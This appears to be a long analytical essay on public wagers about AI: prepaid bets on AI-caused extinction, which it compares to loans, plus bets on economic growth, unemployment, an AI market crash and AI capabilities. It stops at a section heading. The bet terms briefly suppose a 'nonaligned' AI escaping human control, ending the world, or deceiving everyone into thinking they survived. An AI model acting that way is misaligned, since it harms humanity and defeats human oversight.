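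A commenter suggested another reason, which is that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to go badly, so they might win and never collect. In Grilo's example, someone thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by the deadline, but that they have only an 80% chance of being paid if it does. On average they gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake, or $800 on a $10,000 bet. If they put the chance of superintelligence at 50%, they lose $1,000 on average. So a person whose median date was exactly the end of 2028 would be right to refuse if they had any doubt about being paid.

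Grilo was willing to move the deadline later to make up for this, but he acknowledged that no date would work for someone pessimistic enough about payment. Another commenter objected that the Metaculus question measures the time from "weak AGI" to superintelligence, so a dispute over the first milestone could leave it without a clear answer. Grilo has managed to make bets on other terms, including one on unemployment with the forecaster David Manheim. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) says he remains open to bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines.

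### How many offers became bets

Seven offers in these exchanges meet the strict rule, counting each question as one offer however often its terms changed. Marcus made two, Grilo made two to Kokotajlo, and deBoer, Alexander and the *AI 2027* team made one each. Only one of the seven, the *AI 2027* invitation, led to a confirmed bet, and it produced two. The loose rule adds Kokotajlo's three deals, counted as one proposal that was not accepted, and his test with Erdil, which was accepted. That brings the rate to two in nine.

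An acceptance rate of one in seven is probably too low for public offers in general, because people remember challenges that famous people ignored. Moll's offer on growth, for example, was accepted quickly. Counting private refusals would lower the rate, but Grilo's report doesn't give their number. Small stakes may have helped the *AI 2027* team, whose two opponents risked $100 and $800, to find takers. Large stakes clearly don't prevent a bet when both sides want one, as they did on growth.

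## Bets on extinction and AGI in which the optimist pays first

Kokotajlo turned down Grilo's superintelligence bet because money would be worth far less to him after AGI. A bet on extinction is the most extreme case of this problem. Suppose Ana bets Ben $100 at even odds that AI will kill everyone by 2030. If she is wrong, she pays Ben $100, but if she is right, neither of them is alive to pay or collect. She can only lose money, so she should refuse the bet however certain she is, and Ben learns nothing from her refusal.

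A prepaid bet avoids this because Ana can spend Ben's money from the start and repays it, with more on top, only if the world survives.

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, set out this idea on Econlib (2012). He called the contract an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects the premium upfront and pays out only if things turn out fine. He suggested that a pessimist who received $1 might owe $2 after 12 years with collateral and perhaps $4 without it, which are annual returns of about 6% and 12%. An optimist who wants twice as much without collateral is allowing for roughly a 50% chance of not being repaid. Jones thought the hard part was persuading people to trust the pessimist.

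Yudkowsky had a similar idea in 2007. If one person thought gold would become worthless in 2020 and another said 2030, the second could pay the first an ounce a year until 2020 and then receive two ounces a year until 2030. Hanson objected that such bets would mostly reveal interest rates, which combine people's impatience with their doubts about repayment, so nobody could use them to forecast doom. Yudkowsky argued back at first, but later commented on *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post about Jones's proposal, that he should have just said "Oops". Hanson's objection applies to most of the prepaid bets made on AI since.

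### The four bets

Four prepaid bets have published terms. In the table, the optimist is the side that expects the world to survive or AGI to come later. Every repayment rises with inflation, and the last column shows the yearly interest above inflation.

| Optimist and pessimist | Paid at the start | Owed later | The pessimist owes it if | Interest above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017) | $100 | $200 | nonaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030 | 5.5% |
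| Grilo and Colbourn (2024) | €10,000 | €20,000 | Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn (2026) | $250 | $500 | nonaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030 | 21% |
| Self-Embedded Agent and Kokotajlo | $1,000 | $1,100 | there is no AGI in 2030 | about 1% |

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of the 2017 bet, and Caplan published them. A "nonaligned" AI is one that is not under human control and is not pursuing anything people would value. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface at the deadline, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. Neither man can argue that the world is a simulation, or that an AI is tricking everyone into thinking they survived. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, provided that heir inherits more than $200 from him. Caplan would have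 been happy to let Yudkowsky win if the world ended from any cause, since Caplan couldn't collect in any of those cases.

Colbourn accepted the same terms in 2026, with $250 in place of $100. Caplan announced the bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), where he pointed out that he would now double his money in less than four years. He added that people who fear AI should prefer the later bet, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

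Caplan also wrote that until then nobody else had tried to make this bet with him. But in April 2024 Colbourn wrote that he had tried to interest Caplan "to no avail". Perhaps the earlier approach never reached Caplan. Caplan spells the name "Colburn" in his announcement, which he published on his blog, Bet On It, on April 21, 2026.

The bet between Grilo and Colbourn is much larger. Grilo's €10,000 went straight to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns for a halt to AI development (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Colbourn's repayment is due in January 2028, either to Grilo or to an organization Grilo chooses, which at the time was the animal charity The Humane League. The terms mention neither AI nor extinction, so, read literally, Colbourn would also owe nothing if he and all his heirs died in some other way.

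Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million for the next decade. Most of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause, and he saw the bet as a way to raise money for it. Otherwise, he would have put the money in an index fund, which he expected to earn 5% a year after inflation. On that assumption, the bet is worthwhile for him if he receives at least 60% of what Colbourn owes.

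Kokotajlo's bet is about AGI, not extinction. His counterparty, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Self-Embedded Agent, announced it on the forum. The user counts here as a named counterparty because the account is public and its owner posted the terms from it. Ramana Kumar, whom both sides accepted as judge, will decide whether there is "convincing evidence" of a working AGI on a date written as 6/7/2030.

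Self-Embedded Agent gave Kumar guidelines for what counts as an AGI. It should be able, at least in theory, to match any human in virtually all relevant domains, turn vague instructions into tasks, and complete those tasks. It should solve hard mathematical problems unlike any in its training data and hold up against hostile questioning of the kind Gary Marcus is known for. The guidelines also allow Kumar to revise the requirements as people learn more about intelligence.

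### How likely doom has to be

In a prepaid bet the pessimist is paid now and may have to repay more later, so the break-even probability depends on time as well as odds. Let p be the pessimist's estimate of the chance of doom before the deadline, n the number of years until then, and r the yearly interest, above inflation, that would make the pessimist equally happy with money now or later if survival were certain.

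Take a bet that doubles the money, with $100 paid at the start. The pessimist will owe $200 with probability 1 − p. In today's terms that costs (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^n on average. The bet is worth taking if this is less than $100, which means

p > 1 − (1 + r)^n / 2

Yudkowsky's bet runs for 13 years. At an annual return of 2%, $100 grows to about $129, or 65% of the $200 he would repay, so he gains only if he puts the chance of doom above 35%. At 5%, the threshold drops to about 6%. At roughly 5.5% it disappears, because $100 would double by 2030 anyway. An outsider who doesn't know what return Yudkowsky assumes can therefore learn very little from the bet about how likely he thinks doom is.

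Colbourn's two bets are more informative. Each lasts about 3.7 years, so little interest builds up, and the threshold is about 46% at r = 2% and still about 40% at r = 5%. In 2024 Colbourn thought that AGI was zero to five years away and that doom was about 90% likely if it arrived. He told commenters that he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, which is slightly above both thresholds. Grilo calculated, ignoring interest, that Colbourn would lose a little on average, because Colbourn's median date for extinction fell just after the repayment date.

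For Kokotajlo the repayment is 1.1 times the original sum, so 1.1 replaces the 2 in the formula. At r = 2% the threshold falls below zero after five years, so he comes out ahead even if he is certain that AGI won't arrive in time. If the bet lasts seven to ten years, he pays between 1% and 1.4% a year above inflation on a loan with no collateral, a lower rate than almost any bank would offer.

Those terms fit what Kokotajlo had asked for earlier. In *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020), he put a 50% chance on reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, after which money would be worthless to him. He concluded that even a prepaid bet was worse than a low-interest loan, and Self-Embedded Agent's bet in effect gave him such a loan.

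### Why a loan does the same job

The formula compares a bet with doing nothing. But the pessimist can often borrow from a bank instead, and that debt also disappears if everyone dies. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in reply to Caplan's 2017 announcement, asking "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" He thought the bet made sense only as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record.

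iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* spells out the equivalence. Receiving $100 now and owing $200 in ten years is the same as a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. The post suggests that anyone who expects doom and owns land might look for a mortgage that postpones as much of the repayment as possible.

If such a loan costs less than the bet, the pessimist should prefer the loan, however likely doom is. The pessimist repays neither if doom happens, and the loan is cheaper if the world survives. A high probability of doom can make either one attractive, but it is no reason to choose the more expensive one.

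A commenter on Grilo's post told Colbourn that he could borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about 15,000 in four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, even though he had substantial assets. He said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate could rise and he could lose his collateral if prices fell sharply.

At a steady 10%, a €10,000 crypto loan would grow to about €14,200 by January 2028, while under the bet Colbourn will owe €20,000 plus inflation. So if the world survives, the bet costs him at least €5,800 more than the loan, and his fear of AI can't explain why he would pay that. Part of the reason is the risk to his collateral on the loan, and the rest, by his own account, is that he wanted the bet to be public.

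Grilo answered the loan argument by saying that pessimists should borrow from banks until the next loan would be as expensive as a bet, and then take the bets too. Turning down a good bet because loans are cheaper suggests that the person should be borrowing more. This holds for someone who can put more money to good use. Kokotajlo said he couldn't, because he had enough to continue his research and only a much larger sum would make a real difference.

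The same reply partly answers Caplan, who wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their last years, as he thought they would if they took their own view seriously. Kokotajlo expected to still have some savings when the point of no return came. Ordinary lenders also limit how much anyone can borrow, since few will make a large unsecured loan for a decade or more. But the pessimists could probably borrow more than they do, and anyone sure of dying by 2030 would have an obvious reason to.

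### What accepting proves

The loan argument also makes these bets weaker evidence of what the optimists believe. Caplan wrote that he saw the 2017 bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. If the world ends, he loses the $100 he paid Yudkowsky, but he would also have lost it in a savings account. Someone who thought extinction fairly likely could still prefer a 5.5% return to 2% on money they meant to save. Caplan does scoff at the idea of extinction by AI, but his essays are better evidence of that than the bet.

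Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He therefore asked Caplan to bet on the world surviving, hoping to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability". He warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. But he thought it might mean something that survival to 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask, even though he was joking about what to wish for.

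The small stakes would have made the 2017 bet weak evidence of sincerity in any case. One commenter mocked the idea of showing sincerity about the most important question of the day with a sum that was trivial compared with either man's income over 13 years.

Another commenter, who posts as entirelyuseless, described an older bet with Yudkowsky. In 2008 the commenter had paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky would pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a nonaligned superintelligence and the world was not destroyed. This is less like a loan because reaching a date doesn't trigger the repayment. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1%. But his reason could be that superintelligence is unlikely to leave survivors or that it is unlikely to arrive at all, and the commenter thought the question of whether it would arrive mattered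 more. This bet isn't among the four because the evidence for it is one side's recollection.

Colbourn's acceptance is the strongest evidence. He took on a larger debt than he needed to, for a cause he cared about, on terms that could cost him more than €20,000. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence of how likely he thinks doom is, because he would also have a reason to accept if he thought doom only fairly likely and valued the attention highly.

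### Getting the money back

The optimist's main risk is that the pessimist won't repay. A person who expects the world to end has no reason to save for a debt they don't expect to owe. One LessWrong commenter on Jones's idea argued that believing in doom next year is itself a sign that someone is a bad borrower. Others replied that people can still earn the money afterwards, or can put up a house as collateral and keep living in it.

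In 2024 a commenter argued to Colbourn that if the world is almost certainly doomed and extra money might help save it, it seems crazy not to spend all of it now and deal with the damage to one's reputation in the unlikely event of survival. The commenter therefore thought that nobody could accept a bet with them in good faith if the optimist paid first. Colbourn, who put the chance of doom nearer 60%, answered that he wouldn't behave that way even at 90%, because people damaging what everyone shares for short-term gain was "what has got us into this whole mess in the first place".

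Grilo had considered that Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk. He expected that the world would look about as risky in 2027 as in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more desperate than before. He estimated that he would get 90% of the bet's potential benefits. Colbourn's altruistic motive for betting also reassured him.

Setting the money aside would solve the trust problem but remove most of the point of the bet for the pessimist. Colbourn would have to lock up €20,000 of his own money as a guarantee in order to send €10,000 to PauseAI. A commenter told him he would do better to skip the bet and donate his own money, and said Yudkowsky had been making a similar argument to him elsewhere. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, since he saw about a 50% chance of living past the next five years. This is reasonable for savings he would have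 held anyway, because pledging them costs him nothing unless the world survives. He had asked Yudkowsky a further question and got no reply.

Colbourn was by then discussing similar sums with other people, and he described why repayment was hard to guarantee. He would have liked to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the amounts at stake, but he couldn't expect strangers to take his word. He could offer his house as security, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An escrow agent, who holds the money for both sides, would tie it up for years. An automatic contract on a blockchain would require far more collateral than the debt, in case cryptocurrency prices crashed. He thought trust was easier when the payments went to charities.

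In March 2025 an effective altruist arranged a conditional gift with Colbourn instead of a bet. bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US at Colbourn's request. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on that date. bruce published the template for others to use but warned that it might not hold up in court. The implied interest is about 21% a year above inflation, almost the same as in Colbourn's other two deals. The deal works like a prepaid bet, but because both sides set it up as a gift, it counts only under the loose rule.

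### Betting for publicity

Colbourn has been open about betting partly for attention. For about a year before the deal with Grilo, he had been offering similar terms on X for up to $250,000, and one person had accepted, for about $30. He wanted people who dismissed the danger to put up money, and he wanted to show how serious he was. He thought a small bet wouldn't have the same effect, because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one.

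Some readers disliked this. One argued that it is slightly harmful to present a losing bet as a statement of belief while counting on publicity to make up the loss, because it makes it harder to tell what bettors really think. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose. He saw a 50% chance of never having to repay, and he expected his risky investments to more than double by the deadline if the world survived, which would leave him ahead even after repaying.

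He had also wanted to bet with "enemies, not friends", ideally an effective accelerationist (someone who wants AI development to go faster), but his opponent was Grilo, a fellow effective altruist. At least five more people offered in the comments to take the optimist's side, one for a six-figure sum, but most of the offers came from people who already took AI risk seriously. There seems to be a shortage of pessimists willing to bet, not optimists.

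Caplan was closer to what Colbourn had in mind, since he regards extinction by AI as fanciful and has a large audience. But in 2026 they agreed on a stake of $250, a thousandth of what Colbourn had once been willing to bet.

### Payments so far

The optimists have made the opening payment in all four bets, according to their own announcements. In 2017 Yudkowsky replied under Caplan's post and did not dispute that the money had arrived. As of December 6, 2026, no repayment is due yet. Colbourn's debt to Grilo is due first, in January 2028, followed by the two debts to Caplan at the start of 2030 and Kokotajlo's debt later that year.

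Under the gift agreement, Colbourn owed the $3,125 installment in July 2026, because the world had well over a billion people that month. I found no record of whether he paid it.

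## Bets on growth, jobs and AI abilities that are not yet due

In most disputes about AI, both sides will still be alive when the result is known, so the loser can pay then. Seven bets of this kind have published terms and named bettors, and all were still running on December 6, 2026. The first column of the table lists the people who expect some kind of upheaval, such as a boom, a crash or very capable AI. The break-even column gives the threshold for their side.

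| Expects an upheaval | Expects none | Stakes | Break-even | Made | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt Ellen | Marcus Abramovitch | $5,000 against $25,000 | 17% | spring 2025 | end of 2026 |
| Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | December 2024 | end of 2027 |
| David Manheim | Vasco Grilo | $1,000 against $2,000 | 33% | May 2025 | end of 2027 |
| MacAskill, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen | Moll, Andrew Ho | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | August 2026 | end of 2033 |
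| Matthew Barnett | Ted Sanders | $1,000 against $4,000, in shares | 20% | mid-2023 | start of 2043 |
| Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan | $500 against $2,000, in shares | 20% | July 2023 | start of 2043 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Bryan Caplan | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% | around the start of 2025 | end of 2044 |

### Economic growth

MacAskill's side wins as soon as an official release shows that US output per person has grown 15% in a year, which could happen well before the 2033 deadline. Moll's side can't win until the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 comes out in early 2034. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, if a growth figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. The stakes rise with consumer prices.

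At its usual 2% a year, output per person takes seven years to grow by 15%, which is roughly the length of the bet. MacAskill needs that much growth in one year. Even Barnett, as quoted in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, did not expect US growth to pass 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029. If he is right, MacAskill's side can win only in the last four years of the bet. Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), judged both sides sincere and said he would side with Moll.

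Barnett wins his own bets if world output grows by 30% in some year before 2043. Sanders, who saw very little chance that AGI would greatly speed up growth by then, also agreed to pay if the world's energy use grows that much. The bet with Caplan has no energy condition, so Barnett could win against Sanders and lose to Caplan.

Both bets fix the stakes in shares. The loser hands over whatever the original sum would be worth if someone had put it into the S&P 500 index in July 2023. Caplan explained on Bet On It that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be "a trivial sum in 2043". (The Sanders terms use the closing price on July 1, 2023, which was a Saturday, but the Friday and Monday prices would give almost the same result.)

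Shares protect Barnett from winning money that has lost its value, and they may also lower the probability at which he breaks even. Suppose the index would be worth three times as much after an explosion in growth as without one. Barnett would then win the equivalent of $6,000 for every $500 he risks, and he would break even if the chance of an explosion were about 8%, instead of 20%. For someone who would own the index anyway, and so measures wealth in shares, the break-even chance stays at 20%.

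Caplan argues against Barnett that the world is full of bottlenecks, above all political ones. He asks how output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. The bet requires world output to grow by only 30%, but if all the growth came from one country with a quarter of world output, that country would have to grow by 120% in the year. Caplan's figure is therefore about right if only one large economy clears away its rules. A reader replied that countries holding out "could be outcompeted", which would spread the boom, though perhaps not within the same 12 months. When Caplan made this bet, he admitted that he would probably lose an older one to Barnett, on whether AI could pass his exams.

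Karnofsky's bet with Caplan depends on total growth over two decades. World output would have to grow by an average of about 7.2% a year to quadruple between 2024 and 2044, and it could do that without a single year like the one Barnett needs. One year of 30% growth and 19 years of 3% would leave output at about 2.3 times its 2024 level, so Caplan could lose either bet and win the other.

Caplan is also the judge. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output passed either limit in some year, even if official statistics show otherwise. Caplan acknowledges that he is judging a bet he has money on, and the low standard of proof partly makes up for this. He has promised to count production that the statistics might miss, such as the output of factories that AI systems run in outer space for their own purposes. After two years, world output is far from either limit.

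### Jobs and the AI market

The first of the seven deadlines belongs to a bet on a crash. Remmelt Ellen, who wants to organize communities to resist AI companies, thought these companies were burning too much cash on data centers. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, thought customers would keep paying. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, they agreed that Ellen wins if at least two of these three things happen:

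- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter to the end of 2026

Ellen can no longer win. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for that quarter as $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year. Each company therefore took in more than the bet's full-year limit in a single quarter of 2025, and again in a single quarter of 2026, which rules out two of the three conditions. The third is also far from being met. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) implies data center revenue of about $108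 billion, nearly 13 times the limit.

The deadline is December 31, so the bet isn't formally due. Ellen had for some time expected to lose. He put his chance of winning at about a quarter when they made the bet and later cut it to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. He said he was "naturally sticking to the commitment".

Losing the bet is fairly weak evidence against Ellen's wider forecast. He thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment first, while subscription revenue could hold up, and a commenter pointed out that such a crash might not meet the bet's conditions. Ellen had originally proposed measures of investment, but Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or one huge funding round would distort them. They settled on revenue, and Ellen got long odds in exchange. Ellen also thought that investors would pull out if OpenAI and Anthropic each kept losing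 more than $5 billion a year. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Next Web. He expects a crash by 2029, so his forecast has three more years to come true, though a crash in that time would come too late to win him the bet.

Grilo's bet with David Manheim began in the comments under Ellen and Abramovitch's announcement. Grilo, whose median forecast for US unemployment in 2027 was about 4%, offered to stake $10,000 against $5,000 that it would stay at or below 8%. Manheim, whose median was above 6%, accepted at a fifth of those stakes. Under the final terms in Grilo (2025), *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organization of Manheim's choice in January 2028 if the average of the 12 monthly rates for 2027 is above 8%. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one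 of Grilo's choice.

US unemployment is far below 8%. It was 4.6% in November 2025, the highest in four years, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025), and 4.0% a year later, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). For the 2027 average to reach 8%, a rate that started at 4.0% in December 2026 and rose by the same amount each month would have to pass 11% by the end of 2027.

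Manheim could win without AI being the cause. Annual average unemployment was above 8% from 2009 to 2012 because of a financial crisis, and again in 2020 because of a pandemic. He argued that AI companies would displace workers if they did well, and that the market would crash and damage the economy if they did badly. A win for him would therefore be weak evidence about AI, while a win for Grilo would count against both parts of Manheim's argument.

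Manheim said the odds were close to fair by his own estimates, which makes his probability about one in three. He wanted his pessimism on record, and the bet was also a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him in a slump. Dan Keys, a commenter, objected that people learn more from bets when each side expects a large profit, and that bettors who accept roughly neutral odds out of a sense of virtue make bets less informative. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, said 3:1 odds would have been closer to the midpoint between the two bettors' views, because Grilo had just offered Kwa 2:1 on unemployment in 2029. Kwa had declined that bet because he had no strong view on unemployment. Grilo then suggested a bet on world energy use, which Kwa also declined, partly because he thought financial markets would probably offer better odds on anything so unlikely.

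### What AI can do by the end of 2027

The Marcus–Brundage bet is much broader than the economic ones. Marcus and Brundage will together choose a panel of judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. The judges must decide whether a task is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten separate systems, each built for one task, wouldn't qualify.

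Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, and he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but if they were equally hard and independent of one another, AI would need about an 89% chance of doing each one for him to break even.

| Task | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Probably within reach; no record of a test on these terms |
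| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it reliably | Probably met |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | No record of a test |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Doubtful |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No record of a test |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Unclear; "reliably" is the obstacle |
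| 7. Write books of Pulitzer quality | No record of one |
| 8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality | No record of one |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed; strongest case in mathematics |
| 10. Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged the prediction correct and thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. Much has changed since then, especially in mathematics.

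The tenth task is the clearest case. Marcus and Brundage softened it after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns. AI now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the papers can rely only on results that existing formal libraries contain or nearly contain. Marcus has objected that the Riemann proof depended on a huge library that people had built, but this has little force here because the softened test also assumes such a library. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) says the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A system that can produce this should manage 20 ordinary papers, though the judges will want a demonstration.

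The ninth task will probably cause the most argument. In September, Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems "are autonomously resolving major open questions". A month earlier, an Anthropic employee had challenged Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a long-standing result on how many of the relevant points obey the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach in November's full proof, so the judges would have to decide how much help counts as "little". They would also have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science. Mathematicians have few doubts about the stature of the work. Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) describes the mood among colleagues as a mix of fascination and unease.

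The evidence is thinner elsewhere in science. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked for changes in the pace of published discoveries since January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration for software vulnerabilities, some for mathematics, and nothing dramatic for optimizations (better solutions to problems with a measurable score). METR counted only public results, and AI companies may be holding others back.

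On the sixth task, AI writes enormous amounts of code, but people still have to check it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October Ars Technica report on a study in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved. Time spent on review doesn't prove that the code has bugs, but the terms call for bug-free code "reliably" and rule out gluing existing libraries together.

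AI looks weakest on the fourth task. In July 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could get better at a complicated board game by playing it, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models struggled to learn from experience. But the bet requires only "the basics" of a game, and stronger models have come out since July. A forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had given AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or something as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year.

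If AI passes the tasks on films, novels, obituaries, briefs, code and proofs, Brundage would still need two of the other four (games, books, screenplays and discoveries). Games and discoveries are the likelier pair, and he has almost 13 months left. A win is plausible, but his chance is well below 91%. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in early 2025, before that year's mathematical results.

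### Besiroglu's bets

Tamay Besiroglu made a similar bet with Litt, and both men have confirmed it. In March 2025 Litt posted a sarcastic thread on X about the claims people were making for AI. Besiroglu replied by proposing a bet, and they worked out the terms in public. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) describes the test. By March 2030, AI must write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. It can have no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Besiroglu staked $250 on AI succeeding against Litt's $750, so he breaks even on average if AI has a 25% chance of success.

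Like Caplan, Litt was both a party to the bet and its judge. He wrote that he would lean toward Besiroglu if the result was unclear. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* shows that he already expected to lose in February 2026. He conceded in early August, more than three years before the deadline, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. The bet therefore came due even though no AI had yet met the terms.

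Taylor records a $1,000 side bet between Michael Druggan and the X user ludwigABAP. Druggan wins if Litt says at the end of 2030 that AI has generated interesting mathematical research, and loses if Litt says it hasn't. Litt has already called the open questions that OpenAI's model solved in August "pretty interesting", so Druggan looks very likely to win.

Two other bets are not counted here as accepted, because there is no record of either bet's stakes or of both parties agreeing to the terms. Manifold lists a market on a bet between Besiroglu and Mike Knoop about deep learning and program synthesis, two approaches to building AI. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) concerns a bet on Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis.

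### How the losers are supposed to pay

None of the seven open bets has money set aside. All rely on the loser's reputation for payment, although only MacAskill and Moll state this in their agreement. The terms differ on who decides the outcome, when the loser pays and what happens if a bettor dies.

| Bet | Judge | Payment due | If a bettor dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen–Abramovitch | none named | no date | no provision |
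| Brundage–Marcus | a panel both sides choose | no date | no provision |
| Manheim–Grilo | none named | January 2028 | no provision |
| MacAskill–Moll, Albanie–Ho, Cohen–Ho | a neutral person, if needed | on settlement, no date | no provision |
| Barnett–Sanders | none in the main terms | no date | no provision in the main terms |
| Barnett–Caplan | none named | no date | the bet is off |
| Karnofsky–Caplan | Caplan | within three months | no money changes hands, but someone still wins |

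Doubts about payment raise the break-even probability. If MacAskill thought there was only an 80% chance that Moll would pay, the $40,000 would be worth $32,000 to him and he would need a 24% chance of winning instead of 20%. The risk of non-payment matters more for Albanie and Cohen. Ho has promised them $200,000 between them, the largest sum that any one person has at risk in the seven bets. He has a lower public profile than Moll, so a default would damage his reputation less. A boom big enough to make him lose might also make him richer and so better able to pay.

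Marcus and Brundage have the least reason to dispute the result, because each has promised to donate the same amount either way. Manheim and Grilo added what Grilo called "informal signatures" to their terms, but did not agree what to do if the government stopped publishing unemployment figures. When a reader raised this after the announcement, Manheim suggested picking an arbiter or cancelling the bet if the data stopped for political reasons. Grilo would follow the published figures by default, but was open to Manheim's suggestion if both agreed that the data had changed significantly.

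Only Caplan's two bets have a rule for what happens if a bettor dies, and he will be 73 when the one with Karnofsky ends. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, the stakes are void, but one of three substitutes, starting with Alex Tabarrok, will still name a winner. This preserves the public record but weakens half of Karnofsky's bet. He wins if world output falls by half, but a catastrophe on that scale could well kill him or Caplan, and then he would collect nothing. The rule has less effect on the half of the bet that depends on a boom.

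In the bets without such a rule, it is unclear whether the loser's heirs would owe the debt, as Yudkowsky's heirs would owe Caplan. This risk is small for the two bets ending in 2027, but the growth bet has seven years left and involves five people, and Ho's death would affect two of its three wagers.

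## Bets that have come due, and whether the losers paid

Four bets on AI with money at stake have come due under the strict rule. The side that expected slower progress lost all four, and only one winner has publicly confirmed receiving the money.

| Winner | Loser | Loser's stake | How it ended | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. and, separately, Nathan Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu | $500 in each bet | Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December; the deadlines were 2026 and 2030 | One winner confirmed payment by both losers; no record found for the other bet |
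| Scott Alexander | Vitor, a blog commenter | $100 | The judge ruled for Alexander after the June 2025 deadline | Alexander asked for the money; no record found of payment |
| Besiroglu | Daniel Litt | $750 | Litt conceded in August 2026; the deadline was March 2030 | No record found |

Timing explains part of the skeptics' four losses in a row. In a bet on whether AI will do something by a certain date, the person betting yes can win at any time before the deadline, but the person betting no usually has to wait for it. Three of these four bets ended early. Any wins for the skeptics will mostly come later, and Abramovitch's looks set to be the first, at the end of December 2026.

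### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

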